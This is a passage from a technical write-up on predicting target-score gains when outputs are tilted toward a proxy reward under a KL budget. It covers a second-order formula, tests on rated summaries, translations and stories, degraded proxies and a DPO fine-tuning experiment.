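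target gain = √2·ρσ_V√K + BK + smaller terms.

The first term is the closed form. With z for the standardised proxy and v for the target's deviation from its mean, the second coefficient is

B = E[vz²] − (2/3)·E[vz]·E[z³].

Both parts are zero for jointly Gaussian scores. The first is negative if answers with extreme proxy scores, high or low, tend to be worse than average. The second corrects for skewness, because a given tilt uses more KL if the proxy has a long upper tail. For the quadratic example, B is −2c, as expected.

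The formula was tested on summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. One person's rating served as the proxy and the average of the other ratings as the target. In a further test, the language model GPT-4o supplied the proxy. Both coefficients were estimated from 30% of the items and used to predict the gain from tilting the remaining 70%. The table shows the results at 0.1 nats, in each dataset's units.

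| Items and proxy | Actual gain | Average error, first term only | Average error, both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Translations, human | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| Stories, human | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The closed form alone was off by 5% to 24% of the gain. A shortcut that computes ρ from only the two standard deviations did much worse. It assumes that the proxy is the target plus independent noise, in which case ρ equals σ_V/σ_U. On the translations, its estimate of ρ was off by 0.62.

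Choi and colleagues also degraded a proxy deliberately. Here the first term is computed from the measured linear coefficient:

| Proxy | Linear coefficient | First term at 0.1 nats | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 1.111 | 0.351 | 0.325 |
| Original proxy | 0.754 | 0.238 | 0.216 |
| Original plus moderate noise | 0.537 | 0.170 | 0.150 |
| Original plus heavy noise | 0.338 | 0.107 | 0.097 |
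| Original, shuffled among items | −0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Original with sign reversed | −0.758 | −0.240 | −0.258 |

The gain follows the coefficient closely. For proxies that help, the gain is 7% to 12% below the first term. When the sign of the proxy is reversed, the loss exceeds the size of the first term by nearly the same amount as the gain fell short, about 0.02. This is because the reversal flips the sign of the first term in the formula but leaves B unchanged.

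The tests only reweight fixed sets of items, with no training, and their budgets are tiny. By comparison, even best-of-2 uses 0.19 nats. The tests also tilt all items together, so some of the gain can come from favouring easier source texts. A chatbot that has to answer every prompt cannot do this.

In one further experiment, which did involve training, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. They used one reward model to choose the pairs and another, not used in training, as the target. They estimated the linear coefficient from 32 base answers to each of 99 prompts, and evaluated the trained model on 200 other prompts by measuring how it reweighted 32 fixed answers to each.

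At an average KL divergence of 0.04 nats, the first term, computed from the correlation among base answers, predicted a gain of 0.040. An ideal tilt of the same answers, with the same KL divergence on each prompt, gained 0.042, within about 5% of the prediction. The trained model gained 0.021, just over half the prediction.
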